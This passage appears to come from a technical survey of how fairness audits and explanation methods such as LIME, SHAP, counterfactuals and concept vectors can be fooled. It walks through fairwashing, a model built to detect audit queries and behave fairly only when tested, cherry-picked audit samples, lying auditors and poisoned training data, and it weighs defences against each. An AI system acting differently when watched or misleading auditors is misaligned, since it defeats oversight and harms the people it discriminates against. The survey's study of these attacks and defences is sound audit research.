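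The COMPAS list would be hard to defend, since it gets one decision in four wrong and some of the people suing could cite their own cases as examples. The Adult figure also needs a baseline. A rule that refuses everyone has no gap, and it agrees 80% of the time with any model that refuses 80% of people, so an auditor should ask how much better a substitute does.

Misleading one person at a time is even easier, because LaundryML then needs only a list that gives that person's actual outcome and looks fair among the people most similar to them. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 rejected women in the Adult dataset. With the heaviest weight on fairness, they found a list with no gap for each woman.

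Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues followed up with *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), which used four datasets, several types of model and four fairness measures. They built substitutes from rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions (which add up weighted features). The logistic regressions were at most half as unfair as the original models, with a fidelity above 92% on Adult, 96% on bank marketing data, 90% on credit card defaults and 81% on COMPAS. The credit card result means little, because the original models had gaps of at most 4 percentage points.

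The 2019 experiments had suggested that an auditor could catch fairwashing by testing the substitute on new people, because fidelity was slightly lower for people outside the group that the company had built its explanation for. The follow-up found that this drop was usually too small to be convincing evidence. Substitutes also worked for other models. On the Adult dataset, one that matched a neural network on 95% of decisions matched three other models on 93% to 95%, so a company could update its model and keep the old explanation.

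Aïvodji and colleagues had more success with a different check that measures how widely unfairness varies among all substitutes with a given fidelity. If some are fair and others very unfair, one fair substitute is no evidence that the real model is fair. The range of unfairness was wider on the Adult dataset than on COMPAS.

A substitute can also hide which features the model relies on. If race is closely related to neighbourhood, rules about neighbourhood will reproduce many decisions that the model based on race. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built high-fidelity explanations from innocuous-looking features. They found in a user study with domain experts that misleading explanations could manipulate people's trust in a model. Expertise offers limited protection because an expert can judge whether the rules are sensible but not whether the model follows them.

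A company may be able to hide bias without building anything. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that explanation methods often disagree, so a company can pick the one it likes. For example, a bank that favours one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, and not mention that they would also have got it if they belonged to the favoured group.

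### Queries that do not resemble real people

An auditor who can query the model does not have to accept the company's substitute. But LIME and SHAP mostly query the model about people who do not exist. LIME adds random noise to a person's features, so a defendant with two previous offences may become one with 2.6. SHAP fills in features from other records, which can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) plots real COMPAS records alongside LIME's altered copies and shows that the two are distributed very differently.

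They used this difference to build a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it:

1. Take real records and make altered copies in the way that LIME or SHAP would.
2. Train a second classifier, the detector, to tell real records from copies.
3. If a new input looks real, apply the biased rule. If it looks like a copy, apply a harmless one.

The biased rules were as extreme as possible, using only race on the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets and only sex on German Credit. On the first two datasets, the harmless rule used an invented feature unrelated to race. On German Credit, it used the loan rate as a percentage of income.

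The table shows how often the attack displaced the protected attribute as the most important feature. Agreement is the share of real test cases where the finished model made the same decision as the biased rule.

| Dataset | LIME fooled | Agreement, LIME version | SHAP fooled | Agreement, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
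| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The model that fooled LIME discriminated exactly as before. SHAP was harder to fool because its copies look more like real records, so the detector confused the two. On Communities and Crime, a quarter of the decisions no longer followed the biased rule, too many for an owner who wanted to discriminate consistently. If the harmless rule agreed with the biased one half the time by chance, the detector must have mistaken about half of the real communities for copies.

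SHAP also did better when the harmless rule combined two features, with the attack succeeding on only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. SHAP's scores have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and Slack and colleagues explain that this tends to spread the credit over several features when no single one stands out. Changing LIME's or SHAP's settings did not help the auditor, but switching methods sometimes did, since models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

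An auditor with a list of real decisions would have caught all of these models without any explanation method. A rule based on race alone gives every member of one group the same decision and every member of the other group the opposite one, which is easy to see in such a list. The attack is more of a threat when the discrimination is subtler or when the auditor has no real decisions to examine.

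### Defences for LIME and SHAP

One defence is to query the model about more realistic people. When Slack and colleagues used detectors that could not tell copies from real records, LIME and SHAP both ranked race first again. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) follows this approach. Its title refers to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Realistic queries rarely separate features that go together, such as sex and title, so they cannot show which one the model uses. Projecting explanations onto the data has the same drawback.

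*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes another defence, which checks whether a model's output is unusual for that kind of input and uses the result both to detect an attack and to improve the explanation. It reduced the attack's effect on several datasets and worked better for SHAP than for LIME. The paper does not cover owners who use the attack only occasionally, which would leave fewer unusual outputs to find. The method also needs extra queries, which may be expensive if the company charges for each one.

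Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried combining the two methods by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. Alone, LIME resists the attack until the detector is fairly accurate and then fails suddenly, whereas SHAP starts to fail earlier but more gradually. On COMPAS, the combined explanation's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75 (1 would be perfect), then declined gradually.

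Multiplying the scores is risky because an attacker who pushes either one to zero also makes the product zero. In Slack and colleagues' example, the attack changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0, so the product would be 0 whatever the SHAP score. Two negative scores also give a positive product, so the combined score can have the wrong sign. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they used detectors built for LIME or SHAP and never tested an attack designed for SHLIME, so its advantage may not last.

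### Selected samples

Tests of real outcomes avoid these problems because they need only the decision made about each person and that person's group membership. But someone has to choose which people to include. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) considered a company that publishes a dataset as evidence of its fairness. Their algorithm selects the dataset from the company's real records so that it passes a fairness test. They found this fraud difficult to detect both in theory and in experiments.

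How hard it is to detect a biased sample depends heavily on the sample's size. Suppose a bank approves 55% of men and 30% of women. It gives an auditor the records of 100 women, 55 of whom it approved. In random samples of 100 women, the approval rate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The sample's approval rate is therefore about 5.5 standard errors above the true rate, and anyone who knows the true rate can tell that the bank didn't choose the records at random.

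Now suppose the bank gives the auditor only 20 women, with 9 approvals. The standard error is 10.2 points, and the sample's approval rate of 45% is about 1.5 standard errors from the true rate. The usual cut-off is 1.96, so the sample passes as random. If the bank adds 20 men with 11 approvals, the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.82. This passes a common US test, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8, although the true ratio is 0.55.

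The bank could do this without a special algorithm by repeatedly drawing random samples of 20 women until one contained at least 9 approvals, as about one in nine would. With a sample of 100 women, however, it could show at most 38 approvals without crossing the cut-off. If the sample of men showed their true approval rate of 55%, the ratio would be 0.69, and the bank would fail.

Biased data selection can also distort SHAP, which compares a person with a background sample. For a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the background average. If an auditor compares a woman only with other women, sex gets a score of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. An auditor would probably notice a background sample with no men. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) describes a subtler method, which gives more weight to background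 records that make the protected attribute look unimportant. At each setting, the method simulates 100 audits to see how often a fraud test would detect the manipulation. It can hide only one protected attribute at a time.

### Detecting a selected sample

In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied how much bias a company could hide from a fairness audit under close scrutiny. The company gives a sample to an auditor, who computes the ratio of approval rates. A supervisory authority can then use seven statistical tests to compare the sample with the company's full dataset.

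The company looks for the smallest change to its data that raises the ratio enough. Lafargue and colleagues tried methods that select certain real people more often, replace one record with a copy of another, or alter people's characteristics. The tests usually caught the methods that alter characteristics, partly because they create records that do not appear in the full dataset.

The table gives the highest ratio that any method reached without failing any of the seven tests. The full Adult dataset contained 5,000 people, and each of the others contained 20,000.

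| Data | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | None |
| Residential mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income, newer census data | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud, simulated | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

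On four of the seven datasets, the company could not get near 0.8 without being caught. On two others, the true ratio was already fairly close to 0.8, so a small change was enough. The fraud data was vulnerable because only about 1% of its cases are positive. A sample of 2,000 contains around 20 of them, so moving a few changes the ratio a great deal. When an outcome is rare, even a sample of thousands can be as easy to manipulate as the bank's sample of 20.

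These figures assume that a cheating company knows which tests the authority will use and can draw 100 samples before submitting the best one. The authority can prevent this repeated sampling by drawing the sample itself. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors limit the company's freedom to choose the sample, combine several tests and require large samples. The tests compare the sample with the full dataset, so they would be unreliable if the company could falsify its complete records.

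### Whether explanations can certify fairness

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that explanations computed from a model's inputs and outputs can never certify that the model is fair. They call an explanation method fair if people with the same relevant features get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their protected group. They claim that, for any method that only queries a model, there is a fair model and an unfair one that produce identical explanations.

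Popoola and Sheppard's proof sketch generalises the attack on LIME and SHAP. An attacker changes an unfair model's answers only on the inputs that the explanation method will query, so that they match a fair model's answers. The two models then receive the same explanations, but the unfair model's decisions about real people are still unfair. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that methods of this kind are "structurally incapable" of certifying a fair decision process, and that better algorithms will not change this.

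The argument holds only if the model can tell the auditor's queries from real cases. If an auditor submits a random selection of real applications, a model that treats them fairly will mostly treat other applicants fairly too. The auditor cannot be certain about every input, but can estimate the approval gap and the margin of error. The proof therefore shows that LIME and SHAP, as auditors normally use them, cannot certify that a model is fair, but it does not rule out statistical evidence from real cases.

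That evidence is also limited. Popoola and Sheppard describe two applicants who differ only in their protected group. The bank approves both, but its model penalises one more heavily for debt. Comparing approval rates would miss this difference, which could affect who gets approved if the bank later raised its standards. To find it, an auditor has to inspect the model or submit pairs of applications that differ only in the protected attribute, but a model designed to hide bias might detect that these applications are unrealistic.

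Explanations are more useful for finding discrimination than for ruling it out. A company has no reason to fake evidence against itself, so if SHAP ranks race first in a lending model, an auditor should investigate. If race ranks last, the model may be fair, or someone may have hidden its bias. An auditor can get much better evidence than a clean explanation by drawing a sample from the full records, comparing outcomes, and repeating the queries later without warning.

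### Audits of language models by several auditors

Testing a model on real cases is difficult when no single auditor has enough of them. Hospitals and employers have such cases, but privacy rules limit what they can share. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose a way for these organizations to test a language model together. Each auditor queries the model with its own cases and shares only four counts: the number of cases in each of two groups, and the number in each group that received a positive decision. The totals give the same demographic parity gap that one auditor would find with all the cases.

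A fairness audit works only if the auditors are honest. In one test, a model labelled 20.8% of online comments about Christians as toxic and 43.6% of those about Muslims, a gap of 22.8 percentage points. Twenty honest auditors measured this gap correctly. When two dishonest auditors joined and reported large numbers of harmless comments about Muslims, the estimated gap fell below 5 points, the limit for a "fair" verdict.

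To prevent this, Biswas and colleagues split the audit into rounds of 300 queries per auditor and compare each auditor's new counts with its own earlier ones rather than with other auditors' counts, because a hospital and an employer can honestly get very different results. If the most unusual proportion in a report is S standard deviations from the value expected from that auditor's history, the report gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)², with S capped at 8. Suppose half of an auditor's earlier cases in one group were positive, and it now reports 150 positives out of 150. This is about 12 standard deviations away, so the report gets the minimum weight of 1/81.

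They tested the method on a model that sorts biographies into occupations. It labelled 30% of women in healthcare as nurses, compared with 2.8% of men. They ran audits on this case and two less unfair ones, with 1 to 19 dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones. The method reduced the share of audits that wrongly declared the model fair from 97% to 3%. Taking the median of the auditors' results, a standard protection against outliers, still gave the wrong result in 24% of audits. All of the new method's failures occurred in the case with a true gap of 6.3 points, just above the 5-point limit.

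The dishonest auditors in these tests were inconsistent because they adjusted their reports in every round to cancel out the honest ones. An auditor who told the same lie each time would match their own history and keep almost full weight. Honest reports vary by chance, and one that is one standard deviation from expectation drops to a weight of 1/4. A consistent liar could therefore have more influence than an honest auditor. Biswas and colleagues also assume that dishonest auditors do not cooperate and that the provider answers auditors as it answers everyone else. The second assumption is more plausible here than with LIME, because the queries are real comments and biographies. Every model in the tests was unfair, so the results do not show how often the method would wrongly judge a fair model to be unfair.

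### The right to an explanation in EU law

In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues saw a loophole in the EU's data protection law, which provided for explanations without saying precisely what made one valid. The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole on 27 February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The Court held that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A substitute model that only reproduces most of the decisions would not obviously meet that standard. If the company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

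The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a company can still choose which of several possible counterfactuals to give.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. The EU has since delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*National Law Review*, July 2026).

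## From 2019: adversarial examples as measures of robustness and fairness

The search behind an adversarial attack also measures the distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different decision. A long distance means that a photograph's classification is hard to change by tampering, or that a rejected loan applicant would have to change a lot to be approved. Researchers now use these distances to compare the robustness of models and to check whether a model is harder on one group of people than on another.

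### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions, and described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". To find a counterfactual, they keep the model fixed and minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's score for the altered input, y′ is the score the person wants and d is a distance. They raise λ until the score is close enough to y′. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, the formula has one term for changing the decision and another for staying close to the original input.

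Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give the same answer. If the score is linear and d is straight-line distance, DeepFool goes directly to the nearest point on the decision boundary. As in the earlier linear example, its distance is the size of the score divided by the length of the weights. The counterfactual search reaches the same point only when the distance term counts for almost nothing beside the score term. (The paper gives a specific setting at which the two supposedly coincide, but by its own formula the counterfactual would then stop slightly short of the boundary, by 4% for weights of 3 and 4.)

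They also compared the methods on real data, ranking features by how much each method changed them. For neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, the rank correlation between Wachter-style counterfactuals and the two attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, was 0.92 to 0.97. A counterfactual method that searches only among realistic rows agreed less well with those attacks (0.63 to 0.70), but almost perfectly with an attack that also stays among realistic rows (0.98 to 1.00). Agreement depended mainly on where a method searched, and little on whether it was called an attack or an explanation. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues let every method change every feature and used straight-line distance for all of them, which removes two differences that would often exist in practice.

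The choice of distance can change the answer considerably. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes to all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies. This tends to produce advice that involves only a few features. Suppose a lender's score has weights of 3 and 4, and an applicant is one point short of approval:

| Distance to minimise | Change to first feature | Change to second feature |
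|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes (L1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Largest single change (L∞) | 0.143 | 0.143 |

All three changes raise the score by exactly one point. The first is the simplest advice to follow. The last spreads the change as thinly as possible, which helps hide an attack in an image.

Wachter and colleagues observe that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, whereas a useful counterfactual has to describe a situation that could occur. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, instead regard adversarial examples and counterfactuals as formally equivalent but different in meaning. A list of altered pixels explains nothing to a person, while an applicant understands "income".

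Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the true label distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals, since some other input always gets a different label, but it would have no adversarial examples. In his lending example, an applicant could get the loan by earning €5,000 more a year and having one fewer outstanding loan, or by claiming two pets she does not own. The higher income and fewer loans may make her a better risk, whereas the false claim about pets leaves her circumstances unchanged.

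This is a more precise test than the purpose of the search, which depends on who is using it. But if the bank was wrong to reject the applicant because she would have repaid, her lie about the pets leads to the correct decision. Oddly, the lie then isn't an adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition, even though the bank would still consider it fraud.

### Distance to approval in two groups

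Suppose the lender scores applicants with 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b and approves anyone who scores zero or more. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so a rejected applicant's distance to approval is the number of points they fall short of zero, divided by 5.

| Group | Scores of rejected applicants | Distances to approval | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | −4, −6 | 0.8, 1.2 | 1.0 |

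An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 could overturn both rejections in group A and neither in group B. Group B's rejections are therefore more robust, but they are also harder for applicants to overturn, since applicants in group B need to change more than three times as much on average as those in group A.

Averaging over approved and rejected applicants together can hide this. Suppose the lender also approved two people in group A with scores of 4 and 6, and two in group B with scores of 1 and 2. The mean distance to the boundary is now 0.65 in both groups, but group B's rejections are hard to overturn and its approvals are easy to lose, while the opposite is true for group A. A fairness audit that uses distances has to separate favourable decisions from unfavourable ones.

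The comparison also assumes that the same change is equally difficult for everyone. One applicant may need only a promotion to earn an extra €5,000 a year, while another may have no way to earn it.

### CERTIFAI

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, built a single tool around this distance for explaining decisions, testing robustness and checking fairness. It looks for the closest input c that gets a different decision from x, using a genetic algorithm:

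1. Generate random inputs and keep those that get a different decision from x.
2. Give each one a fitness of 1/d(x, c) and select the fittest.
3. Change some feature values at random, and swap others between candidates.
4. Discard any candidate that has gone back to the original decision.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of generations and return the closest candidate.

The search needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any type of model. Users can hold a feature such as race constant or limit another to a realistic range. For tabular data, the distance combines how much the numerical features change with how many categorical features change. For images, the distance is 1/SSIM, where SSIM measures visual similarity and equals 1 for identical images.

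The robustness score, CERScore, is the average distance from an input to its counterfactual. A group's burden is the same average taken over only that group. If we use straight-line distance in the lending example, the burdens on rejected applicants are 0.3 and 1.0.

For an MNIST network with 99.46% accuracy, the search found counterfactuals that looked almost identical to the original digits. With 30,000 candidates and 1,000 generations, it required up to 30 million model evaluations per image, far more than a gradient attack such as Carlini-Wagner needs.

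Sharma and colleagues then scored three ImageNet networks on 5,000 images. Inception-v3 scored 1.17, MobileNet 1.08 and ResNet-50 1.06, where 1 is the lowest possible score. The networks ranked in the same order on an established gradient-based measure. This agreement is weak support for CERScore, because two unrelated rankings of three networks would match one time in six, and the confidence intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 overlap. A genetic search may also miss the closest counterfactual, so a high score can result from a poor search rather than a robust network.

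The score can differ between models with the same accuracy. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, a decision tree, a support vector machine and a neural network all had 95.67% accuracy. Their scores, adjusted for the typical distance between flowers of the same class, were 0.132, 0.235 and 0.241. The decision tree's lower score means that its boundaries ran closer to the data.

The explanations showed why users need to limit the search. For one person at risk of diabetes, the unrestricted search returned a body mass index of 10.1, down from 35.3, which nobody could survive for long. For another, it returned an age ten years higher. With limits, the search returned lower blood glucose for both. On Adult, it found two ways for one person to reach a predicted income above $50,000: a bachelor's degree and a managerial job, or a private-sector job with 70 hours a week instead of 50.

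To test fairness to individuals, Sharma and colleagues ran the search twice for 100 people in Adult with an unfavourable prediction, first with race or sex fixed and then with it free to change. They report three cases:

| Person | Attribute | Distance when fixed | Distance when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| 2 | Sex | 2.44 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Race | 1.23 | 1.23 |

(Each distance is one divided by the fitness value given in the paper.) Allowing race to change can shorten the true minimum distance only if race affects the model's decision. The first two cases are therefore evidence of unfair treatment if the search worked well both times. But a genetic search depends on chance, and the paper doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. The third case is weaker evidence of fairness, because race could affect that person's score without shortening the distance to a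 better prediction.

Burden on the Adult dataset was highest for people recorded as Black or "Other". The network supposedly had 99.2% accuracy on test data, far above the 85% that Ding and colleagues reported for a simple classifier on the same task. The exact results therefore need independent confirmation.

Burden also has to be read alongside approval rates. If two more members of group B applied and each missed approval by a distance of 0.1, the group's burden would fall from 1.0 to 0.55, even though the lender had rejected twice as many of its members.

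### Robustness bias

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, asked whether some groups are easier targets for an attacker. For a group P and a budget τ, they define robustness bias as

| Pr(d(x) > τ, given x in P) − Pr(d(x) > τ, given x not in P) |,

where d(x) is the distance to the decision boundary and the comparison covers only correctly classified inputs. Accuracy can't reveal this bias. In their illustration, two classifiers are both 100% accurate. With the first, an attacker can reach 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With the second, the attacker can reach 30% of each.

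Nobody can calculate d(x) exactly for a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated it in two ways. The first was to attack the image with DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. If the attack succeeds, the boundary is no farther away than the altered image. The second was randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image and gives a distance within which the averaged prediction almost certainly stays the same.

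They tested common image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two datasets of faces, Adience and UTKFace. In almost every combination of network and dataset, some group was less robust than the rest. On UTKFace, where the networks predicted age, faces labelled "black" tended to be less robust in every network, and faces labelled "asian" more robust. People aged 40 to 60 were also less robust, so differences in age could account for part of the racial gap. Whether other groups were more or less robust depended on the network.

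Five of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Some differences between groups were already present after one pass through the UTKFace training data, which suggests that they came from the pretraining.

The estimates are rough. Nanda and colleagues checked them against exact distances, which they could calculate for a simple linear classifier. On whether a group was more or less robust than the others, both attacks matched the exact calculation for 125 of 151 groups. Smoothing matched it for 101, compared with about 75 expected from guessing. An auditor who finds a robustness gap should therefore confirm it with more than one method.

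### Unequal gains from adversarial training

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training helped some classes much more than others. They trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with and without attacked images. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of 8/255.

| Class | Error on normal images, ordinary training | Error on normal images, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
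|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image. After adversarial training, the network correctly classified about two-thirds of the attacked cars but only a sixth of the attacked cats, even though the dataset has equal numbers of both. On normal images, adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. But errors roughly tripled for both classes, so the wider gap might only mean that the network became less accurate overall.

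Xu and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show that this account is incomplete. In a one-feature version, the easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the hard class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the two classes are equally common. The threshold that makes the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

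Now suppose an attacker can move every value by up to 1 towards the other class. The best threshold against this attacker is 0.24, the same one that would suit averages of −1 and 1. This defence moves the threshold towards the class that was already harder to recognise, so on normal data the hard class's error rises to 18.9% and the easy class's falls to 1.3%.

In the CIFAR-10 results, though, adversarial training raised the error on normal images even for cars and ships. The mathematical model can explain why adversarial training hurts hard classes more, but not why all four classes lost accuracy.

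Researchers have since proposed several remedies. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) tries to balance both the original classes of attacked images and the classes the network mistakes them for. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, studied gaps between groups of people rather than between output classes such as cats and cars. They used the Adult dataset to compare how often models predicted a high income for men and for women. The table gives averages over three runs for a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners.

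| Training | Balanced accuracy under attack | Gap without an attack | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 24.2 points |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 18.9 points |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the gap | 71.1% | 10.0 points | 9.6 points |

Adversarial training almost stopped the attack from widening the gap, but did not reduce the original gap. To reduce it, Rivas and Frank had to add a separate limit on the difference between the average predicted probabilities for men and women. Among people who really had high incomes, the adversarially trained network had correctly identified men 8.7 percentage points more often than women. As a side effect, the limit reversed this difference, so that the network identified women 8.7 points more often than men, although the results varied by about 5 points between runs.

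The attacker could change six numerical columns, including the education code, but not the education category, so the two don't match in some of the altered rows. The attack used in training was also weaker than its stated budget of 0.3, because ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1. The experiment is better evidence that robustness and group fairness are separate goals than it is of how either would turn out at a real lender.

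### Individual fairness as robustness to one change

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. One way to write this is |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′), where f is the model's score, L is a constant, and d measures how much two people differ in ways that ought to matter. If sex ought not to matter, two people who differ only in sex are at distance zero and must get the same score. This amounts to requiring that an attacker who can change only the sex column cannot change the score.

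This is easy to test. The auditor changes the column, runs the model again and compares the results. The column has only a few possible values, so the auditor can try them all. The auditor should compare scores as well as decisions, because a penalty for being a woman may be too small to change a particular applicant's outcome.

Wachter and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence can reveal bias but can't rule it out. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which showed that race affected the predictions. The counterfactuals for white students did not change their race, so anyone who looked only at those would have missed the bias.

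Changing one column also fails to detect discrimination through related features. Suppose a lender's model never sees an applicant's sex but rejects everyone who works part-time and approves everyone else. If 60% of the women and 10% of the men who apply work part-time, the model approves 40% of women and 90% of men. It still passes the test for every applicant, because changing the sex on an application leaves the working hours, and therefore the decision, the same.

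Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a stricter requirement, counterfactual fairness, under which the decision must stay the same if the person had belonged to another race or sex. The person's working hours might then have been different too, so the auditor needs a causal model of which features would have changed and by how much, and people can reasonably disagree about that model. Comparing approval rates requires no such model, and in the part-time example it would be enough to prompt an investigation.

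### Manipulated counterfactuals

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, distinguish between how a defence affects fairness and how well fairness measures withstand interference. Measures based on counterfactuals are vulnerable to interference because the distance they report depends on the search for a counterfactual as well as on the model.

A search that follows gradients can stop at one solution and miss a closer one. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that a developer can exploit this by training a neural network so that a small change to the search's starting point leads to a very different counterfactual. The attack worked on four common methods, including the one by Wachter and colleagues.

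A lender could use such a model to pass an audit of burden. Suppose the search finds approval at a distance of 1.0 for rejected applicants in both groups, so the model looks fair. The lender then tells applicants in group A about a small change to their form. Starting from the changed form, the search finds approval at a distance of 0.3. The auditor's calculation was correct for every application submitted, but the two groups don't have the same opportunity to be approved.

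The developer in the study knew which counterfactual method the auditor would use. The paper leaves open whether the attack would work without that knowledge, and whether decision trees and rule lists are vulnerable. On a short form, an auditor can avoid the problem by trying every permitted combination of answers, as with the 924 forms in the earlier Adult example, because an exhaustive search has no starting point to manipulate.

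### Poisoned training data

Someone who can add records to the training data can make a model less fair without access to the model. Suppose the data contain 100 men and 100 women with identical finances, and 55 of each repaid their loans. A model that follows the majority in each group approves them all. An attacker then adds 11 false records of women who defaulted. Now 55 women appear to have repaid and 56 to have defaulted, so the model rejects every woman with these finances.

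The false records make up about 5% of the data. Accuracy on the real records falls only from 55% to 50%, but the demographic parity gap rises from 0 to 100 percentage points. Most real models would respond less abruptly, but the example shows why checking accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of attack.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed a loss function that the attacker maximizes to make a model less fair. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) compared that method with new ones on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset about drug use. It also included an attack aimed only at accuracy, to show that such attacks do not necessarily make a model less fair. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) presented a framework that can attack accuracy and fairness together.

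A lender that buys data or collects it from the public can check for this damage by measuring the gap on records it has verified independently. Testing on a random part of the same poisoned data is less reliable because the false defaults would make the model's rejections look more accurate than they are.

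## From 2021: attacks on explanations by concepts and internal features

A saliency map can show that a network used the pixels on a zebra's flank, but not whether it responded to the stripes, the colour or the outline. Small input changes can also move the highlighted area. Researchers therefore developed methods that describe a network using concepts such as "striped" or features inside the network. These explanations are easier to read than pixel scores, but the network still computes every concept from pixels. Several methods also depend on additional inputs, such as sets of example images, which an attacker can alter.

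### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a way to test whether a classifier associates a class with a concept, for example zebras with stripes:

1. Collect images that show stripes, and random images for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to its boundary and points to the striped side.
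4. For each image that the network labels "zebra", compute the sensitivity score S = ∇h(a)·v, where a is the image's activations at that layer and h(a) is the network's zebra score.

If S is positive, moving the activations slightly in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The concept's score for the class is the share of these images with a positive S.

The same paper tested the method on images that the fast gradient sign method had altered so that the network classified them as zebras. Their scores for stripes had a different distribution from those of real zebras, so the paper suggested using the difference to detect attacks. However, that attack was not designed to imitate the scores of real zebras. Because the ADV² attack could easily imitate normal heatmaps, this kind of detector would need to be tested against an attack designed to imitate normal scores.

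### Changing the images that define a concept

The vector depends on the example images, so an attacker can change the explanation without altering the network or the images it classifies. The attacker in Brown and Kvinge's *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) averages the activations of 1,000 unrelated images, then uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter each striped image so that its activations are as close as possible to that average. No colour value changes by more than 8/255, so a person still sees stripes, but the linear classifier learns a direction that has little to do with stripes.

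They attacked sets of 40 striped images and repeated each test with 70 different sets of comparison images. To score a concept, they averaged S over the zebra images instead of counting how often S was positive. At four layers of an ImageNet classifier, the attack lowered the scores for stripes in zebras from between 0.66 and 0.90 to between 0.17 and 0.44, even when it targeted a different layer from the one being explained. Images altered for this classifier also lowered the scores on two other architectures, at every layer tested except one.

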